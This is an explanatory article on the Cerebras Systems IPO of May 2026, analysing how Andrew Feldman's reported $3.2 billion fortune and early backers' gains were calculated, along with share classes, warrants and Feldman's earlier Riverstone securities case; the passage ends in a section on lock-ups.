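# Andrew Feldman's fortune and remarks at the Cerebras IPO

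## Cerebras, Andrew Feldman and the May 2026 share sale

Cerebras Systems, of Sunnyvale, California, designs processors and computers for artificial intelligence. It first sold shares to the general public in May 2026, through an initial public offering (IPO), and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 14 May. At that day's closing price, co-founder and chief executive Andrew Feldman's shares were worth about $3.2 billion, and early backers held billions more. In interviews, Feldman explained why Cerebras had gone public and warned that US chip manufacturing could need 10 to 15 years to catch up.

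A chipmaker normally prints many copies of a processor onto a silicon wafer, a disc often 12 inches across, and then cuts it into separate chips. Cerebras makes one processor out of the whole wafer. The current version, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3, measures 46,225 square millimetres, roughly the size of a dinner plate, and is manufactured by TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. In its prospectus for the share sale, Cerebras calls the processor 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 chip. Nvidia puts two such chips in each B200 package, and the processor is about 29 times the size of the two combined. The large size is meant to increase speed, because AI models have to move a great deal of data, and data travel far faster within one piece of silicon than between chips.

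Customers use the machines mainly for inference, running a trained AI model to answer requests. Cerebras claims they answer up to 15 times faster than leading systems built on graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells. That figure comes from tests on open-source models, and the company acknowledges that the advantage varies with the model and workload. It sells the hardware and rents out computing time. Revenue rose from $290.3 million in 2024 to $510.0 million in 2025. Cerebras lost $145.9 million on operations in 2025, and its net profit of $237.8 million came largely from an accounting gain on a forward contract.

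### Feldman's career and the Riverstone case

Feldman was 56 at the time of the listing. He grew up on the Stanford University campus, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year's Largest IPO* (2026), and earned a degree in economics and political science there, followed by an MBA. He worked in marketing and product management at two networking equipment makers, Riverstone Networks and Force10 Networks. In 2007 he became chief executive of SeaMicro, which built dense, compact servers. The chipmaker AMD bought SeaMicro for $334 million in 2012, according to GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO*, which calls the Cerebras listing Feldman's second big win. He stayed at AMD as a general manager until June 2014 and has run Cerebras since April 2016. One of his four co-founders, the chief technology officer Sean Lie, had also gone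 from SeaMicro to AMD.

Feldman's time at Riverstone left him with a criminal record. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued him and five former colleagues in October 2006. It alleged that Riverstone had booked sales as revenue even though side agreements let customers cancel, return the goods, or pay only after reselling them. The SEC also alleged that the defendants hid these agreements from the outside auditors and that Riverstone reported almost $30 million of improper revenue, inflating its revenue in four quarters by 14.3 to 23.1 percent.

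Prosecutors brought a separate criminal case on the same alleged facts. In December 2007 Feldman pleaded guilty to one felony count of circumventing a public company's accounting controls, and the court sentenced him to three years' probation and a $5,000 fine. He settled the civil suit in 2008 without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement permanently forbade him to violate the securities laws and required him to pay $289,507 plus interest. When the SEC (2008) announced the settlements, it named three defendants whom the court had barred from serving as an officer or director of a public company for five years. They were Riverstone's chief executive, finance chief and head of sales, and did not include Feldman.

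Feldman admitted a crime concerning the company's internal controls, but he never admitted the regulator's civil allegation of fraud. Press summaries tend to conflate the two cases. For example, Garfinkle (2026), in *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO*, writes that Feldman "pled guilty to accounting fraud".

### From the first filing to the first trade

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC and wait for it to take effect. Cerebras filed its first on 30 September 2024, according to Verdict. It withdrew the statement on 3 October 2025 without having set a share price, after a year of scrutiny over its dependence on a single customer in the United Arab Emirates. Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reports that private investors had put in $1.1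 billion at a valuation of $8.1 billion only days earlier.

Cerebras's second attempt to go public went quickly. It filed confidentially in early 2026 and raised another $1 billion privately at a valuation of $23 billion. Its public filing on 17 April gave neither a price nor a number of shares (Cerebras, 2026). Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, estimated that the offering would raise $2 billion (*AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO*, 2026). Cerebras raised about three times as much.

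A private company's shares don't trade on a public market, so the company and its banks have to find a price by asking investors. The banks, called underwriters, publish a provisional price range, and the company's executives then present the business to large investors in meetings known as a roadshow. Investors reply with orders, which the banks collect in a book. The range isn't binding, and if demand is strong, the company can amend its filing to raise it. On the evening before trading starts, the company and the underwriters agree on a single offer price, which every buyer in the IPO pays, and the banks decide how many shares each investor gets.

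Cerebras went through these steps in ten days.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Shares on offer | Price per share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | First range | 28 million | $115–125 | up to $3.5 billion |
| 11 May | Second range | 30 million | $150–160 | up to $4.8 billion |
| 13 May | Offer price | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion |
| 14 May | First trade | | $350 | |
| 14 May | Day's peak | | $386.34 | |
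| 14 May | Close | | $311.07 | |

By 8 May investors had ordered more than 20 times the shares available, but people familiar with the deal were still talking of a modest rise in the price range to $125–135, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Plan Raising IPO Price Range* (2026). Three days later the company asked for $150–160, and the final price was $25 above the top of that range. Feldman put the orders at more than 25 times the supply, according to Durán's *Cerebras nearly doubles in Nasdaq debut, capping largest US semiconductor listing*. Such multiples somewhat overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only a small fraction of what they request have an incentive to request more than they want.

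Once trading began, buyers and sellers on the exchange set the price, not Cerebras or its banks. Few shares were available because the 30 million new shares made up about 14 percent of the company, and agreements with the underwriters temporarily kept most of the older shares off the market. The stock opened 89 percent above the offer price, peaked at more than double that price and closed 68 percent above it. Anyone who bought at the opening trade and held until the close lost 11 percent.

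Cerebras received none of that rise because it had sold its shares at $185. The gain of $126.07 a share by the close, about $3.8 billion on 30 million shares, went to the investors who had bought at the offer price and to anyone they had since sold to. Nicholas Smith, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, told Shetti, Wang and Cherney of Reuters that day that the valuation was reasonable at $185 based on forecasts of 2028 sales, but "quite high even out to 2028" at the price the stock had since reached. In his view, the offer price was about right and the first day's trading was the anomaly, though the gain could also suggest that the banks priced the shares far too low.

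The first-day reports also give different values for the whole company. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) puts it at $67 billion at the close, and GamesBeat puts it at about $95 billion. Both are right, but they use different share counts. The lower figure multiplies the closing price by the roughly 215 million shares that existed after the sale. The higher one uses about 305 million, the fully diluted count, which adds shares that staff options, stock awards and warrants would create. (A warrant is a right to buy new shares at a set price; the largest here, for 33.4 million shares, belongs to OpenAI, a major customer.) At the offer price, the same two counts give about $40 billion and $56.4 billion.

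### Who sold the shares, and who got the money

Shares sold in an IPO can come from the company or from existing holders. If the company creates and sells new shares, it keeps the money, and every existing holder ends up with a smaller percentage of a richer company. If existing holders, such as founders and venture capital funds, sell shares they already own, the money goes to them. Many IPOs include both kinds of sale.

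According to the Cerebras prospectus, the company itself sold all 30 million shares, so none of the $5.55 billion went to Feldman or the early backers for their stock. The underwriters kept a fee of $130.4 million, a little over 2 percent, which left Cerebras about $5.42 billion before its other expenses. The underwriters also had an option to buy additional new shares at the offer price of $185. With the stock trading far above that, they bought them all, and Cerebras (2026) announced on 15 May that it had sold 34.5 million shares in total for about $6.38 billion. Both totals appear in later accounts, and the $5.55 billion figure excludes the option shares.

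The prospectus slightly complicates the claim that insiders received nothing. Cerebras set aside about $416.1 million of the proceeds for taxes on employees' stock awards that vested because of the IPO, meaning that the shares became theirs. The company held back some 2.2 million of those shares and paid the tax authorities itself, so employees didn't have to find the cash. Feldman held awards of this kind, so part of that tax bill was probably his. But the money covered tax on pay, and he sold no shares to investors.

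At Cerebras's request, the underwriters reserved up to 1.5 million of the 30 million shares, at the offer price, for long-serving employees and people management chose, who could include business contacts, friends and relatives. If they bought the full allotment, they had gained about $189 million by the close of trading.

The sale barely changed control of Cerebras. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The earlier holders have Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each and accounted for about 99.2 percent of the voting power after the offering.

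### The size records

Cerebras's IPO was the largest of 2026 for 29 days. On 12 June the rocket company SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO, about twelve times the final Cerebras total. That more than doubled the previous record for any IPO, according to Revell (2026) in *SpaceX set a new record for IPOs*. Accounts that call Cerebras "the year's largest" date from the weeks between the two IPOs.

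It was also the largest US listing by a semiconductor company at the time. According to Durán, the previous record was the $5.23 billion that Arm, the British chip designer, raised in 2023. Cerebras's initial $5.55 billion exceeded that by only about 6 percent, or by 22 percent including the underwriters' extra shares.

The third record depends on what counts as a technology company. GamesBeat, citing CNBC, describes the deal as the largest IPO by a US technology company since Uber raised about $8 billion in 2019. Rivian, which makes electric vehicles, raised $12 billion in 2021, but the claim still holds if Rivian is classed as a car company, as it is by SiliconANGLE. *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is 'not speculative'* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) places both Uber and Rivian above Cerebras among recent high-profile listings.

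## What the $3.2 billion figure measured

The reported value of a founder's stake is the number of shares multiplied by a share price. Most press accounts gave Feldman about 10.3 million shares. At the offer price of $185, those shares were worth $1.9 billion, the figure in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. At the first day's closing price of $311.07, they were worth $3.2 billion, the figure in JBizNews' *Cerebras Lights Up Wall Street With 68% Debut, Mints Two Billionaires*. At that day's peak price, they were worth almost $4.0 billion, nearly $800 million more than at the close. The share count also depends on which holdings are included.

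### Feldman's share count

A company going public has to list the holdings of its directors, top executives and largest investors. It reports their beneficial ownership, which under US securities rules covers the shares a person can vote or sell, plus any they can acquire within 60 days. Cerebras counted the 60 days from 31 March 2026. In its final prospectus, Cerebras puts Feldman's total after the IPO at 10,144,876 shares, made up as follows.

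| Part of the stake | Shares | Value at $311.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Held directly | 7,449,857 | $2,317 million |
| Held in two trusts | 100,000 | $31 million |
| Stock awards, after tax | 103,353 | $32 million |
| Options he could exercise | 2,491,666 | $775 million |
| Total | 10,144,876 | $3,156 million |

The options are rights to buy shares that did not yet exist. Without them, Feldman's stake at the close was worth $2.38 billion, about a quarter less than the headline figure.

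The trusts are grantor retained annuity trusts, a common estate-planning device. The person who sets one up receives fixed payments for some years, and growth above a set interest rate passes to the heirs largely free of gift tax. Feldman is trustee of one and his spouse is trustee of the other, and each trust holds 50,000 shares. Some of the gain on those shares may go to their heirs.

To receive his stock awards, Feldman had to work for a set time and Cerebras had to go public. In an amended filing of 4 May, Cerebras counted 210,429 award shares for Feldman before tax. The final count of 103,353 implies that the company withheld about 107,000 shares, just over half, to cover his tax. Those shares were worth about $20 million at the offer price, which was his part of the $416.1 million Cerebras had set aside for such taxes.

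This tax adjustment also explains why the share count changed. The 4 May total was 10,251,952, which rounds to the 10.3 million reported in the press. A week later, Cerebras (2026) assumed a tax rate of 44.3 percent for everyone and got 10,158,635. The final prospectus based its count on each person's own tax election. At the closing price, the shares are worth about $3.2 billion under all three counts.

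Based on the vesting schedules in the prospectus, Feldman would have to pay about $8.8 million to exercise his options on 2,491,666 shares, or around 0.3 percent of the $3.2 billion figure. The exercise prices range from $2.40 to $7.89 a share.

Tax matters far more. Exercising an option normally creates taxable income equal to the gap between the exercise price and the market price. If Feldman had exercised all his options at the first-day close and owed tax at the 51 percent rate implied by his stock awards, the bill would have been about $390 million. That would put the value of his stake nearer $2.8 billion, before any tax on selling the shares he already owned. The true rate could be lower, because US law taxes some employee options more lightly.

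### Bloomberg's $3.2 billion and Forbes' $3.4 billion

Bloomberg's $3.2 billion figure matches the value, at the closing price, of the shares Feldman beneficially owned. On the same day, Forbes' *AI Chipmaker Cerebras’ CEO Is Now Worth $3.4 Billion After Long-Awaited IPO* (2026) put his fortune $200 million higher.

An earlier share price could explain the gap. Durán reported the stock at $328 in mid-afternoon, and 10.25 million shares at that price are worth $3.36 billion, which rounds to $3.4 billion. But Forbes also valued chief technology officer Sean Lie's holding at about $1.9 billion, and the same calculation gives only $1.8 billion.

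A wider share count is the more likely explanation. According to Wealth Professional's *Cerebras IPO explodes onto Nasdaq as AI chip frenzy mints billionaires*, Forbes combined a stake of roughly 5 percent with options. The 60-day rule leaves out options and awards that vest later. Feldman had such options on another 358,334 shares, and awards of 956,911 shares that he would earn by staying in his job. Including all such holdings, before tax, brings Feldman's total to $3.6 billion and Lie's to just under $2.0 billion. The Forbes figures for both men fall between the narrow count and this wide one, as they would if Forbes had included only some of the unvested holdings or reduced their value for tax.

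Neither total is wrong, but Bloomberg's is closer to what Feldman could have claimed that week, because Forbes' seems to include pay for work he had not yet done.

### 5.5 percent or 4.5 percent

The 5.5 percent in many reports comes from the 4 May filing and is Feldman's percentage of the Class B shares alone. The IPO added new Class A shares while his number of shares barely changed, so the final prospectus gives his stake as 4.6 percent of all outstanding shares. The underwriters' purchase of another 4.5 million shares lowers that to 4.5 percent.

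Even the 4.5 percent figure slightly overstates Feldman's stake, because securities rules treat his own options as exercised but exclude everyone else's. Without any options, he held about 3.5 percent of existing shares. If everyone's options, awards and warrants turned into shares, his 10.1 million would be about 3.3 percent of the total.

Multiplying 5.5 percent by the $67 billion first-day valuation gives $3.7 billion. This overstates the value of the shares by half a billion dollars because the percentage predates the IPO, while the valuation includes the new shares.

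### $67 billion or $95 billion

The two reported values for the whole company also use different share counts. The $67 billion figure is based on 215 million outstanding shares, and GamesBeat's $95 billion figure is based on about 305 million fully diluted shares. The securities that Cerebras listed as excluded from its outstanding count account for the difference.

| | Shares (millions) |
|---|---|
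| Outstanding after the IPO | 215.1 |
| Staff options | 28.4 |
| Stock awards that vest with time worked | 15.7 |
| Performance awards for Feldman and Lie | 9.0 |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 |
| A second warrant, at $100 a share | 2.7 |
| Class N shares issued in 2026 | 3.7 |
| Total | 308.0 |

The total is 1 percent above the press figure of 305 million, which probably omits one of the smaller items or accounts for the money that holders would pay to exercise. That money is only about $410 million, most of it from the second warrant. The 3.7 million Class N shares existed by the time of the IPO and are missing from the outstanding count only because Cerebras started from figures for 31 December 2025.

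OpenAI holds a warrant to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, or $334 in total. At the first-day close, those shares were worth $10.4 billion, more than three times as much as Feldman's stake. Cerebras issued the warrant in December 2025 along with a contract to supply OpenAI with computing capacity, so the warrant works much like a discount given in stock. Other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company that existing shares represent.

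OpenAI had not earned most of these shares by the time of the IPO:

- About 4.5 million vested in January 2026, when it lent Cerebras $1 billion.
- Another 5.6 million vest once Cerebras' average market value over 30 days exceeds $40 billion, roughly $180 a share, or once OpenAI makes certain payments, whichever comes first.
- The remaining 23.4 million vest in stages as Cerebras delivers capacity. OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys 2 gigawatts in total, and it had committed to 750 megawatts.

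The second warrant probably belongs to Amazon. Cerebras authorised the warrant in 2026 and began a partnership with Amazon's cloud division in March of that year. The holder would pay $100 a share, so the gain at the closing price would be about $570 million, much less than OpenAI's.

The $95 billion figure includes shares that OpenAI receives only if it more than doubles its order, but values them at a price set before anyone knew whether that would happen. It also seems to include the performance awards, which vest in full only if Cerebras reaches a market value of $250 billion. But $67 billion is too low as a measure of what buyers were paying for the business, since employees with $5 options on a $311 stock will almost certainly exercise them. Counting the staff options, the time-based awards, the Class N shares and only the vested part of OpenAI's warrant gives about 267 million shares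 and a value of $83 billion, a more sensible estimate than either published number.

### Awards still to come

Feldman's stake was also set to grow. In February 2025 the board granted him 400,000 award shares, which the company valued at $10.8 million for its accounts. They were worth $124 million at the first-day close. In February 2026, with the IPO approaching, the board granted him three more awards.

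The first award, of 500,000 shares, vests over five years. The board wanted to bring Feldman's holding of about 10 million shares into line with those of the top 10 percent of comparable founder-executives. The second award, of 243,902 shares, vests over four years and is for the previous year's work. From 2027 he is eligible for a new award every year.

The third is by far the largest, at 5.7 million shares. It would have been worth $1.8 billion at the closing price, but the $3.2 billion figure excludes it. Feldman receives a third of these shares if Cerebras reaches a market value of $75 billion, another third at $150 billion and the rest at $250 billion. He has to remain chief executive to receive them. No shares vest in the first six months after the IPO, and he loses any that have not vested after nine years.

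The prospectus defines market value for the targets as the share price times the number of Class A shares alone, whereas the test in OpenAI's warrant counts every class. There were only about 45 million Class A shares at the start, including some 10.8 million employee shares that became Class A at the IPO. Read literally, the definition would require an average price above $1,600 over 90 trading days to meet the first target. If all classes counted, the required average would be about $340, and the target would be close to the first day's market value of $67 billion. The target comes within reach as earlier investors sell, because their Class B shares then become Class A shares.

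### Ownership and votes

All three classes of Cerebras stock carry the same claim on dividends and on whatever would be left if the company closed, but they differ in votes. Each Class A share has one vote, each Class B share has 20, and Class N shares, which OpenAI would receive, have none. A shareholder's voting power can therefore be larger or smaller than their economic stake.

The gap between Feldman's share of the stock and his share of the votes was small at first. Counting his options, he had 4.6 percent of the shares and 5.4 percent of the votes after the IPO. In many technology companies only the founders hold the high-vote stock, but at Cerebras everyone who had invested before the IPO held it too, so Feldman could not outvote them. The fund manager Fidelity had 10.9 percent of the votes and the venture capital firm Benchmark had 9.4 percent. All the directors and executive officers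 together had 24.7 percent.

Feldman's share of the votes could grow without his buying more stock. A Class B share carries 20 votes, but it becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its owner sells it or chooses to convert it. Some transfers, including those for estate planning, are exempt. As the venture funds sell, the remaining Class B holders' share of the votes rises. In the extreme case where every other Class B holder had sold and Feldman had kept his 7.65 million existing shares, he would have had about 42 percent of the votes with 3.5 percent of the stock.

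A founder's Class B shares also convert if the founder dies or becomes incapacitated, or once the founder has been neither an employee nor a director for six months. For this rule, the founders are Feldman, Lie, Jean-Philippe Fricker and Michael James. All remaining Class B shares convert after six months in which none of the four is an employee or director. The arrangement has no fixed expiry date, so it could last for decades.

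### Whether it was a windfall

"Windfall" describes the price of Feldman's shares better than how he got them. He had run Cerebras for ten years by the time of the IPO, and he earned his options over periods of three or four years, during which the company might well have failed. Cerebras' founders write in the prospectus that the market "wasn't ready" for their first systems, delivered in 2020.

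Most of the value, however, came late. At the $36.23 a share that investors paid in September 2025, Feldman's 10.1 million shares would have been worth $368 million, and at the early 2026 price of $89.02, $903 million. Those investors bought preferred stock, which carries extra rights, so these figures slightly overstate what his shares were worth then. Even so, nearly nine-tenths of the $3.2 billion was added in under eight months. The OpenAI contract, which Cerebras valued at more than $20 billion, clearly accounted for some of that increase. The last $1.3 billion came on the first day of trading, when the only change to the company was that the public could buy its shares.

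Feldman had not received the money either, and the closing price came from sales of much smaller blocks of shares than his. By late November, Burleigh (2026) valued the whole company at less than a third of its first-day $67 billion in *CEO of $21 billion Cerebras says it’s minted 1,000 employees into millionaires*, and Feldman called large swings in personal wealth, "both up and down", really stressful.

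## How much Benchmark, Fidelity and other backers gained

Feldman got most of his shares by founding and running Cerebras. The outside backers paid cash for theirs, so their gains have a cost to set against them. Investors measure such a gain in three ways:

- The dollar gain is the value of the shares minus their cost.
- The multiple is the value divided by the cost.
- The annual rate of return is the steady yearly growth that would turn the money, counted from the day of each payment, into the final value. A tenfold gain works out at 26 percent a year over ten years, but 216 percent a year over two.

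The four largest outside shareholders were Fidelity and the venture capital firms Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse. The share counts below come from the prospectus.

| Backer | Shares (millions) | Cost | Value at $185 | Value at $311.07 | Gain at $311.07 | Multiple at $311.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 20.4 | $800 million | $3.78 billion | $6.36 billion | $5.56 billion | 8 |
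| Benchmark | 17.6 | $268 million | $3.26 billion | $5.48 billion | $5.21 billion | 20 |
| Foundation | 15.3 | $37 million | $2.83 billion | $4.76 billion | $4.72 billion | 129 |
| Eclipse | 13.5 | $145 million | $2.49 billion | $4.19 billion | $4.04 billion | 29 |

Fidelity gained the most money but had the lowest multiple. Foundation gained less, but its multiple was 16 times as high as Fidelity's. At the offer price, Benchmark and Fidelity were nearly tied at just under $3 billion each. Fidelity pulled ahead as the share price rose during the first day, only because it owned more shares.

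The amounts invested are less certain than the share counts. Fidelity's figure is solid because Cerebras lists two purchases by its funds that add up exactly to their stake. Benchmark's figure comes from the firm itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). The other two are press figures from Chernova's *Cerebras IPO returned billions to early VCs* (2026). InforCapital, a fundraising data site, gives $147 million for Eclipse, which barely changes the multiple. All the gains were unrealised, and the venture firms' figures don't deduct the share of profits, often about a fifth, that fund managers keep.

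### The list that mixed two prices

JBizNews credited Benchmark with $5.5 billion, Foundation with $4.8 billion, Fidelity with $3.8 billion and Eclipse with $2.5 billion. Each number is a correct valuation of the stake, but the comparison is misleading because the first two use the closing price and the last two use the offer price.

The mistake understates Fidelity's stake by $2.6 billion and Eclipse's by $1.7 billion. It also ranks Fidelity third, although Fidelity's holding was the most valuable of the four at either price.

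### Inside Benchmark's 20 times

Benchmark reported a 12-fold return at the offer price. At the close the return was 20-fold, and Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026) put the stake's value at $5.5 billion. The firm bought its shares at very different prices, so neither multiple is the return on any single investment it made.

| Benchmark's purchases | Shares | Cost | Value at $311.07 | Multiple |
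|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds, from 2016 | 14,385,347 | about $18 million | $4.47 billion | about 250 |
| September–October 2025 | 689,990 | $25 million | $215 million | 8.6 |
| January–February 2026 | 2,527,646 | $225 million | $786 million | 3.5 |
| Total | 17,602,983 | $268 million | $5.48 billion | 20 |

The $18 million is the firm's $268 million minus the two recent purchases, for which the prospectus gives exact amounts. Benchmark invested about 93 percent of the $268 million in the last eight months before the IPO, but that portion accounted for only 18 percent of the value.

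Benchmark's 2026 shares also belonged to different investors than its early shares. Data Phoenix's *Cerebras Series H was partially funded by two special vehicles* reports that Benchmark raised the two vehicles to pay for the 2026 purchase, and Axios reports that a lot of the firm's total investment came from its own general partners through such vehicles. The gain of about $560 million on the 2026 shares therefore went to the vehicles' investors, including the partners. Investors in Benchmark's older fund, which holds the early shares, earned a far higher multiple.

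Because of this history, the totals alone are also not enough to calculate an annual rate. If Benchmark had invested all $268 million in May 2016, a 20-fold gain would be 35 percent a year. But if it invested only $18 million then and the rest in the two recent rounds, the rate is about 76 percent. This is close to a minimum, since any of the $18 million invested after 2016 had less time to grow.

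### Returns by round

Cerebras raised money in nine private rounds before the IPO. The prospectus gives the amounts, and the dates of the first six rounds come from *Cerebras* (2023), a company profile by the data firm PitchBook.

| Round | Price per share | Raised | Multiple at $311.07 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $0.85 | $27 million | 366 | 80% |
| January 2017 | $2.75 | $25 million | 113 | 66% |
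| July 2017 | $8.95 | $65 million | 35 | 50% |
| November 2018 | $16.15 | $80 million | 19 | 49% |
| November 2019 | $18.32 | $272 million | 17 | 55% |
| November 2021 | $27.74 | $254 million | 11 | 71% |
| July–September 2024 | $14.66 | $85 million | 21 | over 400% |
| September–October 2025 | $36.23 | $1.1 billion | 8.6 | held under a year |
| January–February 2026 | $89.02 | $1.0 billion | 3.5 | held under a year |

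How Foundation split its $37 million between rounds is unknown, but the table still puts limits on its annual rate of return. If it invested everything in May 2016, the rate was 62 percent. If it bought only from the company, the rate can't have been above 80 percent, because no round between 2017 and 2021 had a higher rate than the first, and the prospectus discloses no purchase by Foundation since then. The same reasoning puts Eclipse between 40 and 80 percent. The ranges overlap, so the three venture firms can't be ranked by annual rate.

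Fidelity had the highest annualized return, though the lowest multiple. Its money grew eightfold in about eight months, which works out to more than 1,800 percent a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is nearly useless because it assumes Fidelity could have kept finding investments that did equally well. For investments held less than a year, the multiple and the number of months are more informative.

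Investors in the July 2017 and November 2018 rounds earned the lowest annual returns. They paid 11 and 19 times the first round's price, respectively, for a company that had yet to produce a working chip. Their return of about 50 percent a year for eight years is still very high, but they took on much of the technical risk at prices that already reflected some expected success.

### Late investors

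Fidelity co-led the autumn 2025 round with Atreides Management, another investment firm, and bought $700 million of the $1.1 billion in shares on offer. It invested another $100 million a few months later. The shares were spread over 40 funds and accounts, most of them mutual funds open to ordinary savers. Fidelity Contrafund alone held 3.1 million shares, worth $978 million at the first-day close. The savers own the gains in these funds, and Fidelity earns fees for managing the money.

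Alpha Wave Global, which invests in private and public companies, made the best-timed late purchase. In September 2024 it bought 3.1 million shares for $45 million, or $14.66 each, about half the 2021 price. Cerebras had set the $14.66 price in May 2024. By the time Alpha Wave paid, Cerebras valued the shares at $27.02 in its own accounts, so the firm had already nearly doubled its money on paper. At the first-day close, the shares were worth 21 times what it had paid.

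Alpha Wave also bought shares in 2019, 2021, 2025 and 2026. Its 12.1 million shares were worth $3.76 billion at the close. If it bought all its older shares at the prices of the 2019 and 2021 rounds, it paid between $312 million and $374 million for the whole stake, which was then worth 10 to 12 times as much.

G42 missed out on an even larger gain. The Abu Dhabi technology group, then Cerebras's main customer, had agreed in 2024 to buy 22.9 million shares at the same $14.66, for $335 million. The deal needed clearance from the US committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. Cerebras and G42 withdrew their application in March 2025 after agreeing in principle to restructure the purchase, and G42 had not completed it when the deadline passed in April. Those shares would have been worth $7.1 billion at the first-day close. The extra stock would have lowered the price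 of everyone's shares somewhat, but G42's gain would still have been bigger than Fidelity's.

Tiger Global, an investment firm known for large technology investments, led the early 2026 round at $89.02 a share, and its investment had more than tripled in value by the first-day close roughly three months later. Its holding was too small to appear in the prospectus, but given what Benchmark, Fidelity and Alpha Wave put into the round, Tiger and all the other investors together contributed at most $589 million. Tiger's shares from that round were therefore worth less than $2.1 billion at the close.

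### Altman and Brockman

Two of the smaller stakes attracted attention because they belonged to OpenAI executives. Sam Altman, the chief executive, held about 89,000 Cerebras shares in late 2025, and Greg Brockman, the president, held about 77,000, according to court filings cited in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. Altman's shares were worth $16 million at the offer price and about $28 million at the first-day close. Brockman's were worth $14 million and about $24 million.

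PitchBook lists Altman and Brockman among the investors in the November 2018 round. If they bought all their shares then, Altman paid about $1.4 million and Brockman $1.2 million, and each had made 19 times his money.

OpenAI's two top executives had a conflict of interest because they personally owned stock in Cerebras when OpenAI's order transformed its prospects. The value of Altman's shares rose from $3.2 million to $7.9 million between the private rounds just before and just after OpenAI signed the contract, though a gain of under $5 million seems a weak motive for a contract of more than $20 billion. OpenAI's own warrant was worth nearly 400 times as much as his shares.

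### The decision in 2016

According to Venture Capital Journal's *Benchmark, Foundation and Eclipse poised for win with Cerebras IPO*, Benchmark, Foundation and Eclipse were the first investors in Cerebras, in its $27 million round in 2016. That round valued the company at $62.5 million, including the new money.

Investors had good reasons to refuse. Every wafer has some defects, and Cerebras, unlike other chipmakers, couldn't cut out the bad parts and discard them. According to Contrary Research, Trilogy Systems raised more than $200 million in the 1980s to build a chip 2.5 inches on a side, when the reliable limit was a quarter of an inch. The Cerebras founders write in the prospectus that every earlier attempt to commercialise wafer-scale chips had failed. They dealt with the defects by treating the wafer as a network that could route around its broken parts, according to Eclipse's *How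 an unreasonable pitch became the backbone of the reasoning era*.

Investors at two of the three firms already knew Feldman. Pierre Lamond of Eclipse, a veteran of the early semiconductor industry, had backed him at SeaMicro. Steve Vassallo of Foundation had met him in 2009, when Feldman was raising money for SeaMicro. Vassallo didn't invest, but he kept in touch, hoping to back his next idea. Some of the first Cerebras employees worked out of Foundation's office.

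Benchmark had more doubts. Eric Vishria, the partner who took the meeting, had been a venture capitalist for only about 18 months, and his firm had not backed a hardware company in ten years. During the presentation he messaged his assistant to ask why she had let him agree to the meeting, according to an interview reprinted in StrictlyVC's *Cerebras surges 68% in its market debut*. He had changed his mind by the third slide. Benchmark then brought in Bruce Dunlevie, a founder of the firm from the generation that had invested in chips. He thought the task was extremely hard, but that this team could do it if anyone could.

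By their own accounts, the investors were betting on the people at least as much as on the design. They were also fairly patient. Feldman recalls 18 months, some time between 2017 and 2019, when Cerebras couldn't make a single chip work and was spending $8 million a month. That comes to $144 million, almost three-quarters of what it had raised by the end of 2018. Every six weeks he told the board "not yet". The first wafer worked in August 2019.

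Eclipse says it also helped Cerebras by making introductions. Lamond knew Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, and got Cerebras a meeting with the manufacturer it needed. Lior Susan, Eclipse's founder, later introduced Cerebras to G42.

These recollections come from investors who profited. Investors who were just as impressed by a team that then failed have little reason to tell the story. Eclipse also published its account partly to advertise itself. The account mentions an internal memo on Cerebras from March 2016, which would be much better evidence of what the firm expected, but doesn't quote from it.

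Doubts about Cerebras persisted even after it had a working chip. Alvaro Filpo's firm, Fabrica Ventures, invested in 2022 and estimates its gain at more than sevenfold. But Filpo told Morningstar, in *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*, that his firm had thought Cerebras was wrong to sell expensive machines when it could have sold computing through the cloud. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis write in *Cerebras faster tokens please* that until about six months earlier they had considered the processor's technical weaknesses too hard to cover up.

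### The failures that the lists leave out

A list of Cerebras's backers can't show how often investments in chip startups make money, because it leaves out investors who lost money on other chip companies. Morningstar describes semiconductors as a generally difficult field for venture investors over the past two decades, because chips take longer and cost more to develop than software and the established companies are very large.

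A hypothetical fund shows how much failures matter. Suppose it makes 30 investments of equal size and 29 become worthless. If the survivor does as well as Foundation's stake, the fund more than quadruples its money. With Eclipse's multiple it roughly breaks even, with Benchmark's it loses about a third, and with Fidelity's it loses nearly three-quarters. Fidelity didn't have to beat odds like these, as an investor in 2016 did, because it bought into a company with working products and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

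Benchmark's gain also depends heavily on when its shares are valued. At the $14.66 a share that Alpha Wave paid in September 2024, Benchmark's early shares were worth $211 million, about 12 times their cost after eight years. Twenty months later, they were worth $4.47 billion.

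## What the fortunes were worth once shares could be sold

The fortunes reported on the first day were gains on shares that their owners had not sold. Most of the owners could not sell, because they had agreed to wait up to six months. By the time the last restrictions ended in November, the shares had lost about 70 percent of their first-day value. By then Feldman had sold $64 million of stock before tax, or 2 percent of the $3.2 billion.

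### The lock-up

A lock-up is an agreement that stops existing holders from selling for a set time after an IPO. It keeps large numbers of older shares off the market while few new ones are trading. According to the Cerebras prospectus, holders of 71.4 percent of the older shares and options, including all directors and executives, signed lock-ups with the underwriters. Separate agreements put similar limits on the other 28.6 percent.

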